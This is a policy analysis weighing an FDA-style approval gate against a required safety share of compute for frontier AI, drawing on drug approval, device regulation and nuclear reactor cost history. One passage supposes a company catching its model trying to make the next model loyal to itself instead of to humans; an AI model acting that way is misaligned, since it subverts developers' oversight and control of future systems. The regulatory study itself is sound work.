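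Access has improved at some companies since 2024. According to AI Futures Project, the nonprofit evaluator METR has had employee-level access at Anthropic, and many developers have begun sharing information for METR's report on frontier risks. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), the sponsor of the MONITOR Act, called for a law that would put independent monitors inside all AI companies. These monitors could enforce an approval gate by examining test results, which takes scientific judgment. They could also enforce a required share of effort, starting with records of chip use. AI Futures Project thinks protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify those records if the penalties for cheating were harsh.

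The development of a new drug is visible for commercial as well as legal reasons, because insurers generally pay only for products on their lists. A reactor is even harder to build in secret. Training a frontier model also leaves traces, because it takes a large data centre and a lot of electricity and money, so Salvador considers secret training a minor problem.

Salvador is much more worried about secret use. After a supervised training run, the company could copy the finished model and let its own engineers use it without permission. Carpenter and Ezell note that somebody might also steal an unreleased model and use it, whereas a failed drug on a shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone. That is why Salvador places a gate before training as well as after it.

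A share covers internal work automatically, because it applies to all the company's compute. Companies also have less to gain from concealment under a share than under a gate. If the imaginary company with a million chips concealed 100,000 of them, a 25% share would fall from 250,000 chips to 225,000, leaving the company 25,000 more for its own use. Under a gate, a company that conceals a model escapes the whole review of it. Developers might also move work to another country, which would be a problem for both kinds of rule.

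### The industry around the regulator

The drug industry has many companies, but only a limited number work on any one disease, and officials can keep track of them. Officials also get help from doctors, who must act in their patients' interest, insurers, who decide what to pay for, and employees, who report wrongdoing. The AI Now Institute regards these groups as a second line of defence, which has mattered where the FDA's own review was not rigorous enough.

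AI has fewer such helpers. Employers, banks and police forces often use it on people who do not know it is being used and could not challenge it if they did. Smaller AI companies depend on a few cloud providers and are in a poor position to check them.

The small number of frontier developers helps a regulator. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may work only in an industry with few firms, although they say this is unproven. Salvador expects the frontier to stay expensive, but he also cites a projection that the cost of matching a model at his 10²⁶ threshold would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If that happens, a regulator would have to supervise many small developers or let capable models through unexamined.

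A required share of effort for safety research needs a small number of companies with accurate records, but it can work without informal enforcers like the doctors and insurers in drug approval. The requirement could cover only the companies with the most chips, which are easy to find, but a small company with a dangerous model would then be exempt. There would also be few informal enforcers, because customers choosing an AI service have little reason to ask what fraction of the supplier's chips went to safety research.

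### What a veto adds

A regulator's power to veto a release makes safety tests worth more to the company. Suppose a developer expects a model to earn $2 billion and is satisfied with its own tests, but thinks the regulator has only a 60% chance of approving it. Another $50 million of testing would raise the chance to 80%. The extra 20 percentage points are worth $400 million, so the developer pays for the tests. Without a regulator, it would have released the model without the extra tests. Carpenter and Ezell argue more generally that companies test more because the regulator sets a higher bar for release than they would set for themselves.

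Under a 25% share, the same tests would gain the company nothing except credit towards the 25%. Any other safety work would also count, including work that was cheaper or more useful to the business. Once the company reached the required fraction, each further test would cost it money with no return, unless it feared lawsuits or bad publicity.

A regulator's veto also influences how a company behaves beyond the product under review. A drug company earns more from its newest medicines than from its old ones, so it will soon need the FDA's approval again and has reason to stay on good terms with the agency. Salvador expects the same in AI, because new models overtake old ones within about a year and a company caught cheating could face a slower review next time. He adds that aircraft makers need new approvals less often, which may explain why Boeing was willing to mislead the FAA over the 737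 MAX.

Drug regulation offers some evidence of what happens to required work once the regulator can no longer veto the product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments, or 31%. Some of the studies may have needed more time, and a safety share could carry fines that these commitments lacked. Even so, companies that had finished the trials required for sale were much slower to finish studies that could no longer hold up a product.

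Approval also produces public knowledge. The AI Now Institute describes the drug industry before the FDA as largely opaque, much like AI today. Companies now have to give the FDA large amounts of internal documentation, which the agency prepares for public release. The FDA also publishes its own analyses, which sometimes contradict the company's. Doctors and patients therefore learn about the product on sale. By contrast, a plain safety share would produce accounts of how much a company had spent.

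Finally, a regulator with a veto can refuse or delay approval. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), if a model's tests are unconvincing, the regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training on different data. The veto has support in Congress beyond the MONITOR Act. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models and a legal duty of care for AI firms.

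AI Futures Project gives an example of a danger that calls for this power. Suppose a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to it instead of to humans. Slower research would probably help, but the company mainly needs to withdraw the model until it has a remedy. If it kept using the model, it could still fully comply with a 25% share.

The power to refuse approval is legally contested. Critics of an FDA for AI argue that AI systems generate speech, so requiring permission before release would amount to censorship under the First Amendment. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers approval regulation constitutional. Requiring developers to spend a share of their effort on safety largely avoids this dispute because nobody needs permission to release anything.

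A required share of effort is a poor replacement for a gate but a reasonable addition to one, because it can support work that a gate does not encourage. A company preparing for a review concentrates on the evidence it needs for its current model. AI Futures Project admits that even its preferred rule, the ceiling on risk, might do too little for research that produces benefits only years later. A required share could support that research before anyone has devised a test for it.

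### The line between safety and capabilities

The FDA looks at a trial's results, so it does not need to know whether the company's accountants booked the trial as safety work. A safety share does depend on this classification, because an auditor who has counted the chips still has to decide which of them were used for safety research.

AI Futures Project gives two reasons officials would find this difficult. The company knows far more about its research than they do, and most research probably serves both purposes. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it less likely to do something its user did not want and also makes it easier to sell.

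The imaginary company could exploit this ambiguity on a large scale. It uses 400,000 of its million chips for research, and a 25% floor requires 250,000 chips of safety work. It currently labels only 40,000 as safety, so it appears to be 210,000 short. Its managers then relabel some existing projects as safety.

| Existing work | Chips | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying how models work inside; tests for dangerous abilities | 40,000 | Safety | Safety |
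| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | 90,000 | Product | Safety |
| Reducing false answers | 70,000 | Product | Safety |
| Automated testing of new models | 50,000 | Capabilities | Safety |
| Experiments and training runs for more able models | 150,000 | Capabilities | Capabilities |

The company now reports exactly 250,000 chips of safety work without having changed what any chip is used for. To comply as the law intended, it would have had to move 210,000 chips, more than half of its research capacity, to safety work.

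Each safety label in the table has some basis, since refusing harmful requests is a safety measure and false answers can hurt people. An auditor would need a strict definition of safety work to reject these labels, and that definition might also exclude some of the most useful work. If the law counted only research with no commercial value, companies would get no credit for making their products safer. A looser definition would favour safety work that also improves the product over work that reduces performance, even if the second kind mattered more.

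Any rule that fixes a share of spending encourages this sort of relabelling. The incentive is particularly strong here because companies could currently be far below the proposed floor. A company that already spent 24% of its compute on safety would have little reason to relabel other work.

### Publishing instead of judging

Under AI Futures Project's publication rule, the company in the example could no longer relabel its work so easily. If it counted the 90,000 chips that train models to follow instructions, or the 70,000 used to reduce false answers, it would have to give competitors the code and results from that work. It would probably keep both projects private and look for 160,000 chips' worth of other work that it was willing to publish.

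The remedy therefore works well against the relabelling of valuable research, but less well against worthless research. The company could spend those 160,000 chips on large, dull experiments that no competitor would want to copy, and publish all of it. Outsiders might notice and complain, but the work would still meet a rule that required only publication.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the share. AI Futures Project mainly wants to slow the development of dangerous abilities, and chips running dull experiments are at least not making models more capable. Someone who wants the share to produce more safety knowledge would get very little from such experiments.

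The rule would also need a short deadline for publication. A company that could use a discovery for six months before releasing the details would keep much of the discovery's commercial value, especially if models go out of date within a year.

Even sincere safety research will help capabilities to some degree. In its forecasts, AI Futures Project assumes that devoting 25% of compute to safety advances capabilities as much as devoting an extra 5% to them directly. On that assumption, 250,000 chips used for safety research at the imaginary company would advance capabilities as much as 50,000 chips used for capabilities research. Nobody has measured the real effect.

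Publication can also make the research less relevant, since companies may keep their best code out of the experiments. A drug trial avoids this problem because it tests the same medicine the company wants to sell.

AI Futures Project would allow exceptions to limit this drawback, and would instruct the auditors who rule on them to make sure that any progress in capabilities was still published. To do that, the auditors would have to distinguish safety from capabilities, which the publication rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Allowing more exceptions would let the research be more relevant, but would also make the rule depend more on the auditors' judgment.

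The group also describes a rival version that accepts this dependence from the start. Companies could keep their research private. Auditors would check that it was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capabilities insights in its best models. The government would then adjust the floor to account for that gain. This version would permit safety research on a company's real models, but it would lose much of the simplicity that makes a share attractive. Its auditors would need much of the expertise that a gate requires but would have no power to stop anything.

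### Can the gaps close?

Carpenter and Ezell stress that their list of obstacles does not prove that an FDA for AI is impossible. The FDA itself started without the conditions it has today. Under the 1906 law it could act against a bad drug only after the drug was on sale, and it gained its later powers as pharmacology, statistics and the modern clinical trial developed. Some of the phased testing now used for all drugs came from cancer research. Officials might similarly learn how to define and test AI models through lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports.

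The FDA has also learned from experience to use substitutes for the outcomes that matter most. Reviewers often accept tumour shrinkage as evidence for a cancer drug instead of waiting to see how long patients live. An AI regulator would need similar early signs of catastrophe. These would be harder to find, because medical researchers can later check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, but nobody can check an early sign against a disaster that has never happened.

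The other difficulty is that drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and each major reform followed deaths or injuries. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms from AI might leave no chance to learn from them. That possibility is an argument for strict rules before the evidence is complete.

Salvador is more optimistic. He grades twelve obstacles to a gate and concludes that none seems insurmountable. He finds three shallow, four too murky to judge and five deep, meaning that a gate cannot succeed without significant further work. The deep ones include secret internal use, writing a complete list of requirements and showing that a model meets it, all central to the scheme. His conclusion is closer to Carpenter and Ezell's than it first appears, because they doubt that a gate would work under present conditions and he thinks research could change those conditions.

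A required share of effort could start sooner than an approval gate. AI Futures Project believes the government could impose compute minimums with little preparation, while a ceiling on risk would take longer to set up. Its proposed pilots at 5% to 20% would allow the kind of policy learning that Carpenter and Ezell recommend. Officials could track whether competitors copied the published code, how often companies asked to withhold material, and whether safety teams still worked on up-to-date models. But they could not tell from the pilots alone whether the models had become safer, because that would take the same tests that are still missing for an approval gate.

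## How did drug approval slow new medicines, and would a safety share act the same way?

Drug companies introduced 233 new medicines in the United States from 1957 to 1961, but only 76 from 1967 to 1971. These counts, from Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas's *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), include only new chemical entities, or compounds that nobody had marketed before. Congress tightened the drug law in 1962, and critics blame the law for the fall, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall it caused.

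### New drugs after 1962

The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that their drugs worked. They also ended automatic approval, which had let a company start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA rejected it. Companies now had to send the agency their animal results and a trial plan before testing a drug on people. Approval took an average of seven months before the amendments and 27 months by 1967.

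In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's effect. As Grabowski and colleagues describe his method, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs followed demand, such as prescriptions and spending on doctors, then forecast how many would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments. The actual number was far lower, and he attributed the whole gap to the law. A 1976 *Spotlight* profile in the libertarian magazine Reason summarises his wider conclusions: the amendments halved the flow of new drugs, doubled the cost of developing one, and cost the public a net $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

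Peltzman's forecast was based only on demand, so anything else that reduced the number of new drugs after 1962 would look like an effect of the law. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Toxicity tests were becoming more elaborate and expensive, and companies might have adopted them anyway to avoid lawsuits. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that companies would have investigated fewer venturesome drugs even if the entire FDA staff "had gone fishing".

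Another objection is that introductions of new drugs were already falling before the amendments. Beckman, whose thesis drew on interviews at eight drug companies, found that the amendments had no observable effect on an existing decline between 1963 and 1967, although he expected them to reduce new drugs in the long run. Peltzman's averages show no earlier decline. They rise from 39 to 42 to 44 new chemical entities a year over the three four-year periods up to 1962, then fall to 17 and 15. But companies were spending more on research throughout, and Grabowski and colleagues estimate, rather imprecisely, that the number of new drugs per research dollar was already falling by about 10% a year before 1960. The objection therefore holds for research productivity, but a decline at that rate cannot explain the sudden drop from 44 drugs a year to 17.

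### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain because Britain had the same science and the same alarm over thalidomide but a different law. In 1963 Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before they were marketed, but it did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. Until then, companies also submitted their plans for human trials voluntarily. For each country, the researchers counted the drugs that were both discovered and introduced there, and divided that number by research spending about five years earlier.

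| Period | New drugs per $1 million of research, US | New drugs per $1 million of research, UK |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

*Research spending is in constant 1963 dollars.*

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened anyway, the American amendments account for a further factor of about two. A fuller statistical analysis, which assumed that American productivity would have fallen at the British rate of 15% a year without the amendments, gave a similar answer. It found that the amendments had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total rise in cost over the decade.

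The estimate may be too low. British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so the American law probably raised their costs too, yet the method assumes that all of Britain's decline would have happened without the law. The researchers also had only two years of British productivity figures from before the amendments. Later figures give them some support. After 1970, as Britain began to demand proof that drugs worked, British productivity fell by more than half while American productivity fell by about a quarter. But American companies were moving research to Britain in those years, which makes the later comparison less reliable.

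This is good evidence that the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, but it doesn't show which part of the law did so. When the researchers used the FDA's average approval time to measure strictness, they got a factor of 1.86. But approval times had lengthened in the same years as companies began running more trials, so any effect of waiting is mixed with the effect of testing.

### Faster review after 1992

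In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and required faster reviews in return, but left the trials in place. *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues) attributes about two-thirds of the fall in approval times between 1991 and 2002 to this law, and most of its effect came in the first five years.

Drug companies seem to have done slightly more research when approval became faster. John Vernon and colleagues studied seven large companies during the 1990s and found that a 10% cut in approval time raised research spending by 0.9% to 1.7%. But they averaged approval times over each year, which left them with nine observations.

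In *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D*, Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues (2019) compared diseases instead of years. They collected review times for all 171 drugs in the FDA's records for 1999 to 2005 and counted the drugs that companies had in development for the same kinds of disease in 2006. Reviews averaged 466 days, and each disease category had an average of about nine drugs in development. Categories where reviews had taken about three months longer had about one fewer drug.

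That is a much bigger effect than Vernon's. Three months is roughly a sixth of the average review. Vernon's figures imply that lengthening reviews by a sixth would reduce research spending by less than 3%, while Chorniy and colleagues' result implies that a category loses about a ninth of its drugs. Companies may have moved research from diseases with slow reviews to diseases with fast ones, which would lower the count in one category and raise it in another. Difficult diseases may also have long reviews and few promising compounds. Chorniy and colleagues used the number of pages in each FDA review as a measure of difficulty, but acknowledge that this may not remove the problem. The published version, *Regulatory review time and pharmaceutical research and development* (2021), adds that companies probably cannot pass the cost of delay on to consumers.

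By the more cautious estimate, review delays had only a small effect on research, but their direct cost to patients and companies was larger. Philipson and Sun estimate that faster reviews were worth $18–31 billion in total, against a cost of at most $5.6–16.6 billion from less safe drugs. Researchers disagree about whether faster reviews reduced safety at all.

### Medical devices under lighter rules

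The FDA also regulates medical devices, and has sometimes relaxed its rules for one type of device while keeping its rules for similar types unchanged. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) used these decisions to measure what regulation had been preventing.

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes. A Class III device generally needs approval based on clinical evidence, which cost companies $75 million on average in one survey of mostly young firms. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which cost $24 million on average and caused an average delay of ten months. Makers of Class I devices generally only have to register their factories.

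The FDA, on its own initiative, moved twelve types of device, including some soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II. Patents and submissions to the FDA for these types rose by 140% to 315% compared with similar devices, from an average of about eight patents and one submission a year. The number of companies submitting a device for the first time rose by 600%, but from only one every ten years for each type. Companies with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced.

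Moving devices from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on innovation. Patents rose by 62%, though the increase was not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. But the price of medical procedures using these devices fell by 32%.

Serious injuries also fell, with hospitalisations linked to devices that moved to Class I down 61% to 71% relative to comparable devices. Rogers attributes this to manufacturers losing the partial defence in court that FDA clearance had given them, which gave them more reason to prevent injuries. Safety improved most at large companies, which had more to lose than small ones that could go bankrupt.

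Rogers found no consistent change in safety for devices that moved from Class III to Class II, although his preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations rose. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier draft, Fiedler called the results on harm mixed and somewhat noisy. Twelve device types are too few to settle whether the move affected safety.

The FDA had also picked devices that it already considered relatively safe. Rogers found that after a move to lighter rules, the share of reported problems that were serious tended to rise for younger device types and fall for older ones. The dividing line was about 30 years for moves out of Class III and 63 years for moves out of Class II. Frontier AI models are far younger than that. Rogers's results are strong evidence that a gate can keep out new products and companies, but they give little reason to think that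 removing or omitting a gate would be safe for AI.

### What patients gained

A fall in the number of new drugs is a loss only if the missing drugs would have been useful. FDA officials at first replied to their critics that the number of important new drugs had held steady. Peltzman checked ratings by hospitals, state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association, and found that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. If those ratings are right, the requirement to prove that drugs work did little to improve the average drug. But a drug company's former medical director had told the Senate in 1961 that firms marketed many of their failures, and the doctors rating the drugs might not have identified them all.

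The argument that drug approval prevents harm rests largely on thalidomide. An article in *Regulation* (2024), a magazine published by the free-market Cato Institute, argues that FDA reviewers had no reason to suspect the drug's dangers from the data they had, and that the link with birth defects first became apparent in Germany and Australia. But the drug was not yet on the American market when the news arrived, which suggests that an approval requirement can protect people partly because it takes time. The FDA was acting under the 1938 law, so the episode supports a veto on safety grounds but not the extra requirements that Congress added in 1962.

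The same article argues that companies have strong reasons of their own to avoid dangerous drugs, since lawsuits over the arthritis drug Vioxx nearly ruined its maker, Merck. That fits Rogers's finding about large device makers. But the FDA had approved Vioxx, and the lawsuits could not undo the injuries that led to them.

Approval might also help the companies that obtain it. Patients and doctors cannot easily judge a new medicine, and may be more willing to use one that a regulator has examined. Supporters of strict review expect this confidence to increase demand and attract new firms, but drug figures from the 1960s show little sign of this. Average yearly sales of a new drug in its first three years rose from $1.7 million for drugs introduced in 1957–61 to $3.2 million for those introduced in 1967–71. But the whole market was growing, and the average new drug's share of it fell slightly.

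Rogers's device figures are also evidence against a large confidence effect. If companies had depended on strict approval to reassure buyers, fewer would have entered the market when the FDA relaxed its rules, but many more entered. Doctors already knew these kinds of device, though, and confidence could matter more for unfamiliar products.

### One project under both rules

A hypothetical drug shows how these effects combine. It costs 300 to develop and has a 50% chance of earning 1,000. Its expected earnings are 500, so the project is worth 200.

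Suppose the law then requires trials that cost another 150, and the trials and review delay sales by two years. Discounted at 10% a year for the delay, the expected 500 is worth 500 ÷ 1.1², or about 413. The company would spend 450 to gain 413, a loss of about 37, so it drops the project.

A 25% safety share instead requires a quarter of the total budget to go to safety. A company that needs 300 for the drug itself must budget 400. The project is worth 100, so it goes ahead.

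| Rule | Cost | Expected earnings, in today's money | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 500 | 200 |
| Required trials, no delay | 450 | 500 | 50 |
| Two-year delay, no extra trials | 300 | 413 | 113 |
| Required trials and two-year delay | 450 | 413 | −37 |
| 25% safety share | 400 | 500 | 100 |

The trials reduce the project's value by 150, and the delay reduces it by 87. This fits Carpenter and Ezell's point that the experiments cost more than the decision. But neither alone would have stopped the drug, and the trials cause some of the delay.

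The example leaves out patents, which keep running during the trials. Unless the law extends the patent, the company loses two years of protected sales in addition to earning its money later. A smaller market leads to fewer new drugs, though the drop is less than proportional. The blog Healthcare Economist cites a 2015 study by Dubois and colleagues, whose estimate implies that a 10% smaller market would lead to about 2.3% fewer new drugs.

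The example also assumes that the FDA approves every drug that succeeds in trials, but it accepted 73% of applications between 2000 and 2012. If it refused one in five of the drugs that would otherwise have earned money, the chance of earning 1,000 would fall from 50% to 40%. Expected earnings would be 400 even without any delay, and the required trials would be enough to make the company give up. Some refusals save lives, but a company deciding whether to start a project counts them only as a risk.

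Approval can encourage development by increasing confidence in a drug. If doctors used the drug more because it was approved, so that success earned 1,100, the project would be worth about 5 even with trials and a two-year delay, which is just enough for the company to go ahead.

### Which of these effects a share would have

A safety share has only one of these effects fully, which is to make the company pay for work it would not have chosen. The company doesn't have to apply for approval, so it faces no queue and can't be refused. Accounts of its safety spending would do little to reassure customers.

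The required work itself would also affect companies differently under a safety share than under drug approval. The cost of a clinical trial depends mostly on how many patients it needs and how long it lasts, regardless of the size of the drug's market, so trials hurt cheap projects most. Suppose a drug costs 30 to develop and has a 50% chance of earning 100, giving an expected profit of 20. Trials costing 150 would make it hopeless, whereas a rule that 25% of total spending go to safety would raise its cost to 40 and leave an expected profit of 10. This difference may help to explain why inexperienced device makers responded so strongly to lighter rules. *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (Grabowski and Vernon, 1977) also found that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies, which fits this explanation. A safety share should favour big companies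 less, provided that the audits are cheap.

A safety share would add to the cost of early exploration, which drug approval mostly does not affect. A drug company pays for its largest trials only after the smaller ones succeed, whereas a share applies from the first day, even to speculative research that never leads to a product.

### When a share would stop a project

A company that must spend a fixed share of its budget on safety needs a total budget equal to the cost of its other work divided by one minus that share. With a 25% share, it must spend a third more than before to do the same work, so it would drop any project whose expected earnings exceed its original cost by less than a third. For example, a project that costs 300 and is expected to earn 380 has an expected profit of 80 without the rule, but an expected loss of 20 with it, because the total cost rises to 400. The threshold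 would be a ninth with a 10% share and a half with a one-third share.

The burden is lighter if the company already does safety work that counts toward the required share. Suppose 60 of the original 300 was for safety. To keep spending the other 240 on other work, the company would need a total budget of 320, including 80 for safety, so the rule would cost it only 20.

The burden can also be much heavier, depending on what the law takes a share of. Suppose the project is an AI model that would bring in 2,500 in revenue if it succeeds, and the 1,000 is what remains after the developer pays 1,500 for the compute to serve its customers. A 25% share of the research budget still leaves the project worth 100. A 25% share of all compute, which AI Futures Project proposes, also applies to the compute that serves customers. If the model succeeds, the developer must then spend another 500 on safety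 work, which cuts its earnings from 1,000 to 500. The expected earnings are now 250 against a cost of 400, so the project is worth minus 150 and the developer drops it. The developer might be able to raise its prices, since its competitors would face the same rule, but the example shows that a share of all compute can damage a project more than the trials and delay damaged the drug.

These calculations assume that the developer can buy the extra capacity the share requires. Often it could not get more chips quickly and would have to take them from existing research. A developer with 400 research chips split equally among four projects would have to give up 100 chips to meet a 25% share of its research compute. It could cancel the least valuable project, even if that project was profitable, or slow all four, so that nine months of work would take about twelve. At a discount rate of 10% a year,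 a three-month delay reduces expected earnings of 500 by only about 12, but the loss would be far greater if a competitor outside the rule launched first.

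## What made reactors expensive, and what corresponds to construction in AI?

Companies that began building American reactors in the late 1960s paid $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars. Those that began ten years later paid about nine times as much, according to the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). These are *overnight costs*, which leave out interest, as if the company built the plant in one night.

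These figures support a warning about AI mandates only if safety rules caused much of the rise in reactor costs and similar rules would raise the cost of software in the same way.

### Later plants cost more than earlier ones

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined the overnight costs of 107 US plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Engineers usually expect a company to build the tenth copy of a design more cheaply than the first, and an average across designs could hide such savings, so the paper also examined the four most-built standard designs separately. Costs rose in all four. The first plant was the cheapest of its kind in three cases and among the cheapest in the fourth.

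The researchers then compared 61 cost categories for one Westinghouse design in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, accounted for 72% of the increase. The federal database behind these figures attributed the increase to the spread of safety rules and companies' reactions to them, but also mentioned designs that reached the site too late and low worker morale. The 72% therefore can't be used as a measure of the cost of regulation, although it includes some of that cost.

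They came closer to measuring it for the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. They attributed about 30% of the rise in its direct cost between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections interrupting work on site. Research and redesign accounted for another 30% or so, some of it also for safety. Most of the rest came from a decline in workers' productivity that the rules did not directly require. But the building's direct cost was only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. The Institute for Progress applies the 30% to the cost of whole plants, which the study does not support.

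### Rules, suppliers and managers

The energy analyst Charles Komanoff reported in his 1981 book *Power Plant Cost Escalation* that the number of federal "regulatory guides" on nuclear plant design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The guides were non-binding advice from the regulator's staff, but following them improved a company's chances of a quick and favourable review. Companies strengthened structures against earthquakes, separated equipment so that one fire could not disable both the main system and its backup, and tested components under harsher conditions. Komanoff cited an industry association's estimate that such changes roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per unit of capacity during the 1970s, and tripled the engineering.

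Komanoff did not share the industry's interest in blaming regulators. He spoke at a large anti-nuclear rally in 1979, when opponents of nuclear power often argued that reactors were expensive because making them safe was expensive.

Some of the new rules dealt with hazards that engineers had overlooked. Reactor designers had not considered earthquakes, for example, until a company proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault in California.

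Costs also rose for other reasons. *Cost escalation in nuclear power*, a report that drew on research at Caltech, links the increases before 1970 partly to bottlenecks among builders and suppliers. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3* (Davis, 2018) recounts that in 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, listed late deliveries of components among the main causes.

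Management also made a large difference. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, cite a government analysis that found overnight costs were 35% lower where the owner managed construction itself. In their own comparison of two model plants of the same size entering service in 1987, the well-run plant cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months to build, while the typical one cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months.

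The typical plant cost $1.31 billion more, including interest. Forsyth and colleagues attribute 40.6% of that difference to the design and management team, 26.1% to construction subcontractors, 22.2% to the regulator and 11.2% to equipment suppliers.

The regulator's 22.2% depends heavily on one assumption. The researchers attributed to the NRC all the rework caused by starting construction with an incomplete design, because the NRC often ordered design changes in that period. They acknowledge that the design team shares some of the blame. By their figures, this rework makes up about 17 of the 22 percentage points. On the other hand, the method leaves out any cost common to both plants, so a rule that made every plant in 1987 more expensive by the same amount would not appear in the difference.

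### The dispute over other countries

Reactor construction costs have not risen everywhere, which is evidence that neither safety rules nor the technology itself makes rising costs inevitable. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collects overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. By its figures, the cost per kilowatt in South Korea fell by about half between the first reactor, begun in 1972, and the cheapest, begun in 1997. In France it rose much less than in the United States.

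They also found that American costs jumped after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted. Reactors under construction at the time that later opened had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, rejected the international conclusion. They objected that overnight costs exclude the expense of slow construction, that the researchers had not released their data, and that the French figures left out €10 billion of construction-related costs. The early American figures included small demonstration reactors that had little in common with later plants. South Korea was the only country whose costs fell in the modern period, and its figures came from the national nuclear utility without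 an independent audit.

Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that their critics were confusing different things, such as the trend in actual costs and the gap between a plant's estimated and final cost. The distinction is fair, but it does not answer the objection about interest, and the Korean figures are still not independent.

The two sides also disagree about Three Mile Island. Koomey and colleagues accept that the accident led to stricter rules and higher costs, but they point out that 40% of American project cancellations came before it and argue that the industry was already in trouble. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, by one of the three researchers behind the international data, answers that regulation had also become stricter before the accident. In 1971 a federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the Atomic Energy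 Commission had to assess the environmental effects of each plant. The commission stopped licensing for about 18 months and revised its rules. By the institute's figures, reactors completed under the new rules cost about 25% more and took over two years longer to build.

The institute is right that cost increases before 1979 do not rule out regulation as a cause, because regulators were adding rules throughout the 1970s. But the jump in costs after the accident does not isolate the effect of those rules. The reactors still unfinished in 1979 would probably have cost more than average even without the accident, because some were already late for other reasons.

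| Source | Cost measured | Part ascribed to safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Eash-Gates and colleagues | Rise for a whole plant, 1976–87 | No figure; rules contributed to the indirect costs that made up 72% |
| Eash-Gates and colleagues | Rise for the containment building, 1976–2017 | About 30% to safety-related interruptions on site |
| Komanoff's 1981 book, citing an industry association | Materials, equipment and labour per unit of capacity, 1970s | Roughly a doubling |
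| 1980 study cited by the Institute for Progress | Whole plants, late 1960s to mid-1970s | An increase of 176% |
| Lovering and colleagues | US reactors finished after Three Mile Island | A large part of a 2.8-fold increase, with no exact share |
| Koomey and colleagues | US and foreign plants | No figure; one cause among several |
| Forsyth and colleagues | Gap between a typical and a well-run plant, 1987 | 22.2%, mostly by assumption |

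These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Together they are strong evidence that safety rules added a great deal to the cost of American reactors, especially in the 1970s. They also show that badly run projects cost far more than well-run ones under the same regulator.

Some evidence suggests that the stricter reviews made plants safer. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) found that a 1% longer review for an operating licence was associated with 0.4% fewer reported safety incidents per month. He compared reactors of similar age and technical type, but does not claim to prove that the longer reviews caused the improvement. The incidents were also minor, so the result is weak evidence about the risk of a meltdown.

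### How a rule change disrupts a half-built plant

A *backfit* is a new safety requirement that a regulator applies to a plant already designed, under construction or running. Suppose a new fire rule requires more space between two sets of cables. Engineers redraw the route if the plant is still only a design, but once the walls are up, workers may have to pull out the cables, cut new openings in the concrete and seal the old ones. Other crews who need the same room have to wait or work elsewhere, and equipment arrives before anyone can install it.

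Komanoff found that such changes also gave contractors less reason to save money. Contractors would not agree to a fixed price for work that might change, so owners used contracts that paid whatever the work cost plus a profit.

Even small problems became slow to fix. In an ordinary power station, a crew that finds a pipe blocking another part can move the pipe. At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, workers had to record the conflict, refer it to an engineer and wait for an approved drawing. This took days or weeks, and it happened thousands of times.

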